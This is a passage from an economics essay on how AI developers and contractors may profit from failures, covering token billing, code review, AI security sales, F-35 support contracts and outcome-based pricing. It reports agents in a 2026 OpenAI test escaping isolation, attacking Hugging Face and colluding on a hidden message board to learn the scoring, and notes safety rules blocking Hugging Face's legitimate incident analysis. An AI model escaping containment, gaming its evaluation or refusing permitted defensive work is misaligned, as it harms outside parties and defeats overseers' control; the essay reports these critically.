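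Waste of this kind is also hard to remove. In one experiment covered by *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, researchers cut 38.4 percent of the tokens that an agent received from its tools, but the bill rose 6.8 percent because the agent used extra turns to look for the missing information. But the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5 times between harnesses, the programs that feed a model its files and run its commands, even when they ran the same model. So some harness makers have found savings that others have missed or not looked for.

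Who makes the harness affects the incentive to look for wasted turns. A developer that sells both the model and the harness and charges by usage earns money on every wasted turn, while a company that buys the model from another developer and sells a harness for a flat monthly fee pays for the wasted turns itself.

Many developers have both usage-billed customers and flat-fee subscribers. Individual subscribers pay Anthropic a flat fee up to a usage limit, and until they reach it their retries cost the company money. Suppose a change makes everyone retry more, with 60 percent of the extra attempts coming from usage-billed customers and earning the developer $1 each, and 40 percent coming from subscribers and losing it $1 each. The developer then earns an average of only 20 cents per extra attempt. It could write separate versions for the two groups, but that would be hard to justify if anyone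 found out.

### Token counts that customers cannot check

Usage billing also allows what economists of credence goods call overcharging. Customers normally see only the finished text, not how the model split it into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens. A dishonest provider could report four tokens and charge double. The paper proposes charging by the character, which customers can count for themselves, but this would not stop a provider from making its answers longer.

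*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents five methods by which a provider could secretly lengthen answers. All five raised the bill substantially while leaving the answers about as useful. The paper also describes a test in which customers add an instruction that should make the answer longer and measure how much it grows. If the provider is already padding its answers, the instruction has less effect than it should. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test for false token counts.

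These experiments show that cheating is possible, but not that any real provider does it. A large developer would also risk a lot for a small gain, since it could lose its biggest customers if a single message about padded answers leaked. The tests are more useful for checking smaller companies that run freely downloadable models for others, because they compete mainly on price and have less reputation to lose.

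### How customers react to waste and poor quality

Business customers are paying attention to what they spend on AI. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber et al., 2026) describes how Uber used up its annual AI budget within months and then changed how its engineers used agents. By August, its cost per 1,000 model requests was almost 34 percent below the peak, although its usage and total spending were still rising. AI spending per employee fell in August, according to data from Ramp, which handles business expenses.

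Developers also lose sales when their models disappoint customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers that growth weak by Anthropic's standards and thinks the main reason was that its models had become less useful in practice than its rivals', particularly OpenAI's. He also mentions customers' objections to how long Anthropic kept their data, and a possible summer lull.

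Each ten percentage points of growth in that quarter was worth about $1.2 billion. If 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue still came from usage billing, failed attempts would have had to add nearly 9 percent to those customers' bills to make up for losing ten points. A clearly worse model might add that much, but a small neglected inefficiency would not, and it would be unlikely to drive away enough customers to reduce growth by ten points. So competition probably deters developers from letting their models fall behind, but does much less to deter waste that customers hardly notice.

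Longer contracts could weaken this discipline by making it harder for customers to leave. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, but the company has been offering them cheaper tokens in return for multi-year deals with a minimum spend. According to Kahn, in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than it had earned from usage in the previous six months. Until a customer reaches the minimum, such a deal also removes the reward for failure, as a flat repair fee does, because a failed attempt uses up tokens the customer has already paid for and brings the developer no new money.

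### Selling both the code and the review

Programming is one of the largest uses of AI agents, and some companies now sell both AI that writes code and AI that checks it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a review tool called Bugbot, and in December 2025 it bought Graphite, which makes code-review software. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which writes software, and a separate product called Code Review.

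Automated code review costs a noticeable amount. Cursor introduced Bugbot in 2025 at $40 a month per person. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it charged by the token and said the average review cost $15 to $25. At $20 a review, a company would pay $40,000 a month to have 2,000 code changes reviewed.

Suppose that company also pays the same vendor $100,000 a month to write the code. With a better coding model, only the riskier half of the changes would be worth reviewing, so the vendor would lose $20,000 a month, a seventh of its income from this customer. The vendor could still expect to earn more by releasing the better model if the customer would otherwise have more than a one-in-seven chance of moving to a rival. Vendors of coding tools compete hard, so that chance may be high, but it would be lower if the customer had built its process around one vendor's tools.

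*Agentic Code Review* (Addy Osmani, 2026) collects measurements of how AI has affected code quality. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, followed 22,000 developers as their teams used more AI. Incidents per code change more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3 percent. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, examined 470 changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI as in those written by people alone.

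Osmani points out that both companies gain from alarming figures. The size of the changes also explains part of the gap, since Faros found that changes written with AI were 51 percent larger on average. If that held in CodeRabbit's sample, the AI code had only about 13 percent more issues for the same amount of code. But the people who depend on the software care about the total number of issues, and the volume of code has grown fast. GitClear, another measurement company, found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, while their own productivity rose by only about 12 percent in a year.

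Review income therefore comes from the volume of code as well as from mistakes in it. Four times as much code needs about four times as much checking even if the quality is unchanged, and code written by people needed checking too. Only income from avoidable defects counts as failure revenue, and no vendor separates it out.

Vendors that sell only code review argue for separating it from code writing. CodeRabbit's Xu and Ye (2026), in *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, point out that Bugbot by default uses a model from the same family that writes Cursor's code, so it may miss the writing model's mistakes. They cite one study in which models failed to correct 64.5 percent of their own errors, and another in which code passed 9 to 17 percentage points more often when models from the same family tested it. They compare this to accounting, where a US law passed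 after the Enron scandal required companies to keep their outside auditors separate from the accountants who prepare their books.

CodeRabbit and Qodo also profit from defects. *In the age of vibe coding, trust is the real bottleneck* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Qodo raised $70 million to sell what its founder calls a trust layer for AI-written code. These companies don't write the code, so they can't raise the number of defects, but they have an incentive to exaggerate them. They also aren't fully independent of AI developers. CodeRabbit runs its reviews on models from several providers, so AI developers can earn money from the checking even when an outside company does it.

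Some independent evidence supports using different reviewers. An engineer whose results Osmani describes ran four review tools, including CodeRabbit and Bugbot, on 146 real changes. The tools flagged 617 places in the code. Of these, 93.4 percent were flagged by just one tool, and none were flagged by all four. Osmani concludes that a team should run two tools that work differently. However, the tools would also overlap this little if many of their flags were trivial or wrong, and in one benchmark only about half of CodeRabbit's were correct.

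Paid review seems to help where there was little review before. Anthropic reported that its tool raised the share of its internal changes receiving a substantive review from 16 to 54 percent, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as wrong. That fits the view that paid monitoring makes systems safer. But these are the vendor's own figures, and they don't count the defects the tool missed.

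### Selling protection against AI-assisted attacks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, so that they could fix their software first. In May OpenAI launched a similar effort called Daybreak.

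Anthropic and OpenAI are both building cybersecurity businesses. *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing with the US securities regulator named cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity but warned that attackers could use the same AI abilities. Anthropic's product, Claude Security, scans a customer's code, suggests patches for review and checks each later change for new flaws. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the product also reopens a finding if an old flaw comes back. OpenAI gives approved security companies access to its models, which they build into their own products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects cybersecurity to be a "huge business" for the company within two years.

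One objection is that these companies build a tool that helps attackers, then charge everyone else for protection. Dotan and colleagues note that customers "might not have much choice" about buying from the companies that caused the problem. A developer neither gains nor loses when someone falls victim to an AI-assisted scam, but a developer that sells protection benefits from the threat because frightened companies buy more scans.

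The usual reply is that the ability to find flaws would spread anyway. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, comparable to Mythos. He also notes that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding it first, so Aisle's work probably makes those models look closer to Mythos than they were. Even so, if one company holds back a flaw-finding model, an equivalent is likely to exist elsewhere within months.

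This reply also weakens the suspicion that a developer would leave its safeguards weak to sell more protection. If attackers can easily use a rival's model, one developer's weak safeguards add few attacks, and the developer would share any extra security sales with other vendors. Suppose its weak safeguards add $100 million a year to what companies spend on AI security tools. With a fifth of that market and a 50 percent margin, it would make $10 million in profit. If Anthropic lost one-thousandth of its revenue because customers disliked the misuse, it would lose about $67 million a year in sales at its third-quarter rate, or about $34 million in profit at the same margin. That loss depends on customers learning which model the attackers used, and often they won't.

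A company gains from fear of attacks whether or not its own model causes any, so the temptation to overstate the danger is stronger. Schneier suggests that withholding Mythos was a good way to raise Anthropic's valuation, since the model was very expensive to run and the company did not seem to have the resources for a general release. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) also suspected a shortage of resources, although he shared the company's concerns about misuse. Another researcher quoted in the article thought the restriction would appeal to chief security officers, who decide what large companies buy. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that in August the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter with Google, Microsoft and dozens of others, warning that little time was left to strengthen defences, which several of the signatories'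 companies sell.

An AI developer's warning about its own model can be good marketing and still be true. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, reports that Anthropic's Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the company's previous flagship. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to find 271 flaws and fixed them. But Schneier and Lie complain that Anthropic published these successes without saying how often the model flagged sound code, so outsiders couldn't tell how representative the results were. They also object to a private company deciding whose systems to defend first, and call for independent audits.

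Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run, because a flaw they fix is gone for good. He is less hopeful about the next few years, since attacking seems easier than repairing and some old systems cannot be patched. Anthropic's own figures also give reason for concern in the short term. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's models found over 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, of which people had checked about 6,000. At that rate, checking the rest would take nearly two more years. When it announced a wider security programme, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

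Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends its reports without a person checking them first, which leaves the projects' maintainers to do that work unpaid. Paying customers seem happier. One AI company founder told Dotan and colleagues that the models had partly replaced expensive outside consultants, and another said that constant monitoring had become cheap enough to be worth buying.

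### How much the security business is worth

The market for protecting AI systems is still small. The research firm Gartner expects companies to spend $2.8 billion on it in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and nearly $7.7 billion in 2028, according to Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), a Chinese article on the business of controlling AI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was about six times Gartner's figure for all of 2026. A developer that made its agents less safe to win a share of that market would risk a large business for a small one.

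The forecast leaves out AI tools that protect ordinary software, such as Claude Security. CrowdStrike's $6.26 billion in yearly subscriptions suggests that this market could be much larger, but AI developers did not cause most of the flaws in that software. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems, so demand might fall once companies have fixed them. Demand for recurring scans would then depend on flaws in new code, much of which AI agents now write.

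Developers also earn money from monitoring. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) quotes the market analyst Brad Gastwirth as saying that security agents running alongside working agents create "another inference workload that did not previously exist". If monitoring adds 10 cents to every dollar a customer spends on agents, a developer that made its agents safe enough to run unwatched would lose monitoring revenue equal to a tenth of its agent revenue. But it could also expect customers to give those agents far more work, so it would probably earn more overall unless customers already trusted the agents with nearly everything.

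### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safety limits reduced. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one, according to Huxiu. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

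OpenAI earned no fees from this failure, because the agents were working for the company itself. It didn't get the repair work either. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, the models' safety rules blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. Anthropic lost that business too, because the limits on Mythos stopped Hugging Face from using it. OpenAI had to investigate the incident and explain it publicly, and by November it faced a lawsuit from the state of California.

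OpenAI did not obviously lose customers over the incident. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic struggled against its rivals that quarter, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed users. The break-in had not harmed customers' own work, so they had less reason to react to it than to a model that wrote worse code. We can't tell how much more OpenAI would have sold without the incident. But if this pattern holds in other cases, buyers punish developers for failures in the buyers' own tasks and leave courts and governments to deal with harm to outsiders.

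The break-in may have helped OpenAI sell AI defences. On the day it released Astra in September, it held a separate session on the model's cybersecurity abilities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pitching AI defences to electricity companies. Dotan and colleagues accept that OpenAI may have raised the alarm about Hugging Face out of real concern, but have no doubt that the general panic was good for sales.

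Other companies gain more clearly from such incidents. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, told reporters that its yearly subscriptions had grown more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars. Chinese specialists told Huxiu that companies rarely pay for AI security until an accident harms them or a regulator requires it. One of them, an engineer who builds agents, gave a reason for neglect unrelated to selling protection. Developers add safety limits cautiously because any limit added for one situation can make the model worse at something else.

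Anthropic's legal form should also discourage it from profiting from harm. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This balancing duty gives the directors wide discretion and doesn't specify how to price a failed attempt.

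### Records and tests that would show the incentive at work

Developers that bill by usage can see from their logs how often customers repeat a request, abandon a task or undo the agent's work, so they could publish the share of billed tokens that went on failures. Comparing how long they took to fix the same kind of waste in products with different billing would be more telling. If a developer fixed wasteful retries within days in a product it sold for a flat fee but took months in one it sold by usage, the billing would be a likely cause of the delay, provided the two faults were equally hard to fix.

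Outsiders could copy the experiment with Austrian repair shops. A researcher would send identical programming tasks to the same developer through a flat-fee account and a usage-billed account, then compare the tokens used and the success rates. Because the cost of the same task can vary twofold between runs, the researcher would need many repetitions and would have to keep the model, settings and harness the same. A difference would suggest that the developer treats the two groups of customers differently. If there were no difference, that would rule out such favouritism, but not waste that affects both groups equally.

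To test the quality of a vendor's reviews of its own AI-written code, a large company could assign changes at random to the vendor or an independent reviewer, then count how many later caused an incident. It would need thousands of changes in each group to detect a small difference. To learn whether review income slows the vendor's work on its coding model, an investigator would need the vendor's internal plans, especially any evidence that managers delayed a fix because it would have reduced review sales.

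The equivalent documents in security are the ones in which managers decide when to release a model and how strict its safeguards should be. The critics have a strong case if managers cite forecasts of security sales there as a reason to release sooner or leave out a safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI could also report their security revenue separately and publish, with outside checks, how many known attacks used their models. Growth in a developer's security business would look innocent if nearly all the attacks used other developers' models or exploited old flaws, but much worse if attacks using its own model and its security sales rose together after each release.

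## Can contracts pay for reliability instead of repairs?

A buyer that can't tell whether a supplier neglected prevention can still change what it pays for. It could pay for aircraft that are ready to fly, or for finished tasks, and pay nothing extra for repairs or failed attempts. The supplier would then profit from preventing failures, and nobody would have to inspect its engineering. This works only if buyers can measure robustness well enough to pay for it, which is disputed. Supporters point out that airlines have bought engine support by the flying hour for decades. Sceptics reply that a supplier controls only part of any result worth measuring, and that it will try to improve its score whether or not failures become rarer.

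### Why contracts measure availability

Few military support contracts measure how often a product fails, though that is the obvious thing to measure. *Reliability or Inventory?* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) explains why. The military often signs a separate contract for each engine, radar or other module, and reviews the results every few weeks or every month. A module may fail only once in that time, or not at all. The number of failures also depends on how much crews fly, which changes with the military's plans.

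It can take years of failure records to tell whether a redesign has made a part more reliable. Suppose a module fails twice a month on average across a fleet, and a redesign cuts that to 1.6 times. By a rough calculation, even a buyer that accepts a 5 percent risk of mistaking chance variation for improvement would need about six years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

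Availability is much easier to measure, because anyone can count how many aircraft are standing idle on a given day.

### More spares or better parts

A supplier can meet an availability target with either more spares or better parts, and Kim and colleagues built a model to find out when it would choose better parts. The customer pays

payment = w + p × s − v × B

Here w is a fixed sum, s is the number of spares the supplier stocks and p is the price of each spare. B is the number of aircraft idle for lack of a spare, and v is the penalty for each idle aircraft. A traditional support contract has no penalty, and a performance-based contract has no price per spare. The customer requires a certain level of availability, and the supplier decides how many spares to stock and how much to spend on making the product last longer between failures.

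In the model, a supplier with a traditional contract never spends anything on reliability, because it sells more spares when the product fails more often. A supplier with a performance-based contract may invest in reliability, depending partly on who owns the spares.

Suppose the pumps on a fleet fail 20 times a month and each repair takes a month, so about 20 pumps are in the workshop at any time. The supplier needs 27 spares to keep the average number of idle aircraft below 0.15. A redesign that halved the failures would reduce this to 15 spares, 12 fewer. Each spare costs $100,000 to make and another $50,000 to store, insure and finance over the contract, and the redesign costs $1.5 million.

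A supplier that owns the spares and pays all these costs would save $1.8 million by redesigning the pump, so it does. If the military owns the spares and pays to keep them, the supplier saves only the $1.2 million it would have spent making them, so it doesn't redesign the pump. If the military buys each spare for $120,000, the supplier would pay for the redesign and also lose $240,000 in profit on spares.

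In general, a performance-based contract leads to the best mix of spares and reliability only if the supplier owns all the spares. Kim and colleagues found that the customer usually owned them, partly because armed forces feared suppliers would mismanage them. Adding a price per spare to a performance-based contract makes the mix worse.

The model assumes that neither side minds risk and leaves out the cost of each repair. A supplier that pays for repairs itself has some reason to improve reliability even under a traditional contract. Where reliability is too expensive to improve, the two contracts lead to the same product.

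The Pentagon required performance-based support for all new weapons from 2003, and early results looked good. Availability rose from 67 to 85 percent for the Navy's F/A-18 E/F fighters and from 62 to 94 percent for its Aegis cruisers. These figures have no comparison group, and more spares could explain them. The aircraft-engine study by Guajardo and colleagues is better evidence, because it measured reliability and accounted for customers choosing their own contracts. In its published version, engines were 25 to 40 percent more reliable under performance-based contracts than under time-and-materials contracts. The researchers thought the likely reasons were more frequent scheduled maintenance and more careful work at each visit. This is good evidence that paying for results improves upkeep, but it doesn't show that designs improve too.

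### Who should bear the risk

The other 2007 model by Kim and colleagues, which found that the best contract combines three kinds of payment when either side dislikes risk, also shows how large each one should be. In that model,

payment = w + α × C − v × B

where C is the supplier's cost and α is the share of it that the customer repays. A higher α protects the supplier from unexpected costs but gives it less reason to control them. It also makes spares cheaper for the supplier, so a smaller penalty is enough to reach the same availability.

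If neither the customer nor its suppliers mind risk, the customer should charge every supplier the same penalty for each idle aircraft, because a missing $10 part grounds an aircraft as surely as a missing $1,000 one. If they are averse to risk, the best penalties can differ between suppliers. Kim and colleagues calculated the best contracts for a fleet of 156 fighter aircraft with an availability target of 95 percent, using real failure rates and repair times and assuming that larger companies are more willing to bear risk. When costs were very uncertain, the best contract repaid 92 percent of a small landing-gear supplier's costs but only 35 percent of a much larger engine maker's. The engine maker's penalty for each idle aircraft was 11 times the landing-gear supplier's.

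The longer a fleet is in service, the easier its support costs are to predict. If the supplier dislikes risk more than the customer does, the best contract then reimburses less of the supplier's costs and raises the penalty. Pentagon guidance has recommended a similar sequence, starting with cost-plus contracts and moving towards fixed prices with incentives. This order protects suppliers while costs are uncertain, but makes the penalty weakest in a weapon's early years, when fixing a poor design would bring the most benefit.

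### What the F-35 programme paid for

The F-35 fighter shows how hard it can be to pay for reliability instead of repairs. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) examined the support contracts with Lockheed Martin, which is responsible for everything on the aircraft except the engine. Lockheed earns a base fee and can also earn incentive fees.

Readiness fell while the programme was paying these fees. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the mission capable rate, which is the share of time that an aircraft can fly and carry out at least one of its missions, fell from 67 to 44 percent. The full mission capable rate, which is the share of time that it can carry out all of its missions, fell from 38 to 25 percent.

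For 2020 to 2023, the programme office paid Lockheed more than $114 million of the roughly $269 million available for improving readiness and the supply of parts, although both stagnated or got worse over that period. Lockheed earned this much partly because the targets were low. It received 40 or 50 percent of the readiness fee for reaching a minimum rate well below what the armed forces had asked for.

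The other reason is that the programme office and Lockheed met every quarter to adjust the measured rates. The contract listed causes of poor readiness for which Lockheed was not responsible, such as late deliveries by the military or maintenance that a unit had put off. In 19 of 39 periods, the adjustment raised the full readiness rate to a higher payment level. Lockheed earned about $55 million for full readiness and about $59 million in fees for the supply of parts. GAO estimated that it would have earned $30 million for each without the adjustments, which therefore nearly doubled the total.

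GAO found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so the figures don't show that Lockheed cheated. It would be unfair to charge a company for an aircraft that stood idle because an Air Force unit postponed a repair. But the armed forces wanted aircraft ready to fly, and Lockheed controlled only some of what that required. Kim and colleagues assume that the customer can trace each idle aircraft to one supplier. On the F-35, the two sides had to negotiate every quarter over which idle aircraft were Lockheed's responsibility.

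Paying the fee in steps made these negotiations more valuable to Lockheed. Suppose a company earns $4 million if readiness reaches 40 percent and nothing below that. At 39 percent, persuading the customer that the Air Force caused the missing point is worth $4 million. If the fee were $200,000 for each point above 20 percent, the company would still earn $4 million at 40 percent, but winning the same argument would be worth only $200,000.

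### Lower targets in the later contracts

In 2024 the programme office dropped readiness as a measure and based the incentive only on the supply of parts. The target was for stocks at the bases to meet 77 percent of demand, down from 80 to 82 percent in the three previous years. The rate had already reached 76 percent at the end of 2023. Lockheed earned just over $3 million in incentive payments under this contract, worth about $1.6 billion. Officials said the incentive was meant to keep the company engaged in negotiations over the next contract and to check that it could meet a minimum standard.

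Lockheed's contract for 2025 to 2028 ties its fees to the share of aircraft that cannot carry out all their missions because they lack parts. Lockheed starts to earn fees when that share falls to 38 percent, and the most demanding target is 24 percent. The programme's own goal is 15 percent. In a fleet of 800, 192 aircraft would be short of parts at 24 percent, compared with 120 at 15 percent. Officials described 24 percent as a step towards reaching the goal before 2030, which is reasonable if the next contract sets a stricter target.

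They also argued that Lockheed has more control over parts than over readiness. That should reduce disputes, but Lockheed also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and no fee now depends on how well it does so. No fee rewards longer-lasting parts either. The US government owns the spares until mechanics fit them to an aircraft, and the programme wants to spend about $7.3 billion more on spares and repair materials by 2031. Lockheed and its suppliers will therefore sell parts, and Lockheed will earn a fee if enough of them are in stock. This is close to the combination that Kim and colleagues found least favourable to reliability. The F-35 does need more spares now, because the programme bought too few in the past, but the programme could end up permanently stocking more spares instead of fixing parts that wear out too soon.

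Officials told GAO that Lockheed had a lot of leverage in negotiations with the programme office and considered the armed forces' requirements unattainable. The military also lacks some of the technical data rights it would need to give the work to somebody else. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general recommended tying the fees to those requirements, but the Pentagon disagreed, partly because changing the contract would mean lengthy negotiations.

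A buyer that pays for results needs accurate records of them, and the records here were also poor. The programme office and Lockheed had agreed to replace a payment formula that overstated performance, but nobody recorded the change. The office gave GAO three versions of the spreadsheet it used to calculate the fees.

These contracts are a poor test of the theory because they only added incentive fees to a base fee. In the model, every idle aircraft costs the supplier money, but Lockheed kept its base fee even when readiness fell. GAO recommended changing the approach in future contracts and suggested penalties for poor performance, stricter thresholds or no incentive fees. In draft comments, the Pentagon agreed with the recommendation.

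### Why the engine maker met its targets

Pratt & Whitney, which supports the F-35's engine under a separate contract, has met its sustainment targets since 2022. GAO says it did so after responding to problems raised in GAO's 2021 and 2022 reports. GAO does not compare the two companies' contracts, so any explanation of the difference in their performance is partly guesswork.

The most likely explanation is that the engine maker has a narrower job. Whether a squadron has enough working engines depends mainly on how quickly workshops repair them and how many spares there are. Full readiness also depends on the canopy, the software, the other systems and the mechanics from three armed services. A narrower measure makes it harder for either side to blame someone else.

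The engine targets may also have been easier to reach, since GAO doesn't say how demanding they were. Better management in general is a less convincing explanation, because in 2024 Pratt & Whitney delivered all 123 of its new engines late. Willingness to bear risk probably doesn't explain the difference either, because both companies are part of very large corporations.

The next few years should be a harder test, because older engines will need mid-life servicing and the factories that make their parts also make parts for new engines. If Pratt & Whitney keeps meeting its targets, the case for narrow measures will be stronger. Auditors could also compare how far each company's targets exceeded its starting performance and how often adjustments raised its fees.

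### Service credits

Software suppliers usually promise a level of service and give a service credit, a reduction in the bill, if they miss it. Fujitsu's payments to the Post Office and the partial refunds from security providers worked this way. The usual measure is uptime, the share of time the service is running, which both sides can record automatically.

Uptime is easy to measure, but the credits for missing an uptime target are often too small to affect how a supplier builds its software. Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 a month for a records system and gets a 10 percent credit if uptime falls below 99.9 percent. The system can be down for about 43 minutes a month before the supplier owes anything. A seven-hour outage would cost the supplier $5,000, and would cost the hospital $700,000 if each hour of disruption costs $100,000. Once uptime falls below the target, a longer outage doesn't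 increase the credit unless the contract sets larger credits for lower uptime.

Service credits are even less suitable for AI systems, because a system that answers every question wrongly can still have perfect uptime.

### Outcome-based pricing

Under outcome-based pricing, a supplier earns nothing for wrong answers. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports that several prominent AI providers are promoting this kind of pricing. In a recruitment example from Amazon's 2026 guidance for businesses that use AI agents, the customer would pay one sum for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire.

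Outcome-based pricing stops suppliers from profiting from failures only if the contract defines success properly. In 2023, the software company Intercom began charging $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent resolved. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. Some of those customers had their answer, but others had probably given up. If 200 of 1,000 "resolved" conversations ended because the customer gave up, Intercom would earn $198 from failures.

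Recruitment has the same problem of shared responsibility as the F-35. A successful hire depends on the salary and the manager as well as on the AI system. An agent paid per hire also has a reason to recommend people who are likely to accept the job over people who would do it best.

The supplier may also avoid difficult work. If an attempt costs it $1 and a success earns $3, it can expect to lose money on any task with less than a one-in-three chance of success, so it will want to refuse such tasks or give up on them early. An open refusal helps the customer, who can then give the task to a person, but quietly giving up after one cheap attempt does not.

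Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think outcome-based pricing will spread if customers find it attractive enough. If providers compete mainly on performance, customers may keep paying for computing. If a few providers dominate the market, only the largest customers may be able to negotiate outcome-based pricing.

### Paying for the better model

Customers often can't see which AI model answered them, so a provider can send a request to a cheaper model than the customer expects and keep the difference. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suspect a milder version of this in a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that less thinking raises the provider's profit. That is true for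 subscribers who pay a flat fee, but customers who pay by the token also pay less when the model thinks less. The changes also made the product faster, so they are weak evidence of a profit motive.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, worked out what a customer should pay to make the better model the provider's most profitable choice. In the simplest case, each answer either passes a test or fails it, and the customer pays only for a pass. Let p and q be the chances that the strong and the weak model pass, and c_H and c_L what an attempt costs the provider with each. The provider earns p × t − c_H on average with the strong model and q × t − c_L with the weak one, where t is the payment for a pass. It prefers the strong model if t is more than

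(c_H − c_L) / (p − q)

In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) report results for two older Claude models on a public benchmark for AI agents. Opus 4.1 passed 61 percent of the time and 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, at costs of 27.03 and 8.05. If those are dollars per attempt, the customer must pay more than $18.98/0.11, or about $173, per pass for the supplier to earn more by running Opus 4.1. At that price, the average payment per attempt is about $105, nearly four times the cost of running Opus 4.1.

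The price is so high because the two models are close in quality. If the weak model passed only 20 percent of the time, a payment of about $46 would be enough, and the customer would pay $28 per attempt on average. Saig and colleagues found the same pattern in tests of code-writing models, where the easier of two problem sets needed higher payments because the largest model had a smaller lead on it.

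Customers rarely know a provider's costs. Saig and colleagues show that a customer can still design a contract that works if they know an upper limit on the difference in cost. In their programming tests, this uncertainty raised the payment by about 15 percent. The tests used small open models from 2023, so the method is more useful than the amounts.

Checking every answer can also be expensive. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which the customer looked first at an answer's length, which costs nothing to measure. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for any answer of at least 250 tokens without checking it. A more expensive AI system compared shorter answers with a reference answer, and the customer paid $0.47 for those that compared well. The customer was 14 percent better off than under the best simpler contract, which based payment on length alone.

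The calculation assumes that the provider can choose only among three models, each with its usual spread of answer lengths. A real provider could tell the cheapest model to write at least 250 tokens and collect three cents every time without an inspection. The customer would have to add this option to the calculation to find out whether the contract still worked.

### When the customer can leave at any time

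The $173 payment is also based on the customer buying a fixed number of attempts. Most customers can stop at any time, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can reverse the provider's choice.

If the customer pays $180 for each pass, a little more than the minimum, the provider earns an average of $828 over ten attempts with the strong model and $820 with the weak one, so it uses the strong one. If the customer instead has only one task and leaves as soon as an attempt passes, the provider receives $180 with either model, so its profit depends only on the cost of reaching the first pass. That cost averages $44 with the strong model and $16 with the weak one, so the provider uses the weak model and earns $28 more. A higher payment would not change this, because it would raise the provider's income equally with either model.

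This may not be a bad result for the customer. A task takes two attempts on average with the weak model and 1.64 with the strong one, and the price is the same. The strong model's extra cost is worth paying only if each failed attempt costs the customer more than about $78 in lost time and clean-up. The weak model may be the sensible choice for a short program with good tests, but the strong model could easily be worth it for an agent that can damage a company's records when it fails.

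A different contract pays one large sum only if every answer passes. When the number of tasks is fixed, this is the cheapest way to get the provider to use the strong model. With ten tasks, a payment of about $37,900 would just cover the strong model's cost, because that model passes all ten only about once in 140 tries. Few providers would accept that risk. The contract also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the customer then never owes the payment. A provider that expects this will use the weak model.

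Velasevic and colleagues propose an "anytime contract", under which the provider does better by supplying the strong model, no matter when the customer leaves. The payment depends on a running statistical test of which model the customer is probably getting. In the example, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the strong model by 1.22 (0.61/0.50), and each failure by 0.78 (0.39/0.50). Seven passes in ten attempts make the strong model only about 1.9 times as likely as the weak one. The customer would need about 125 tasks for a reliable answer. A company with thousands of similar tasks a month can collect that evidence in days, but the buyer of the aircraft module would need years.

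The researchers prove that a payment of this form keeps the most the customer might owe as low as possible. That maximum rises if the strong model costs more or is harder to tell apart from the weak one. The basic version requires the customer to know how often each model passes, but the researchers also offer an approximation for customers who don't. The theory covers a provider that chooses between two ways of using its models. In the researchers' experiments, the contracts sometimes deterred other kinds of cheating too.

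### How each side can game the contracts

All these contracts depend on someone judging whether the supplier succeeded, and either side may try to influence that judgement. A customer who decides which AI answers pass can avoid paying by rejecting good work. The table lists the easiest ways to exploit each arrangement.

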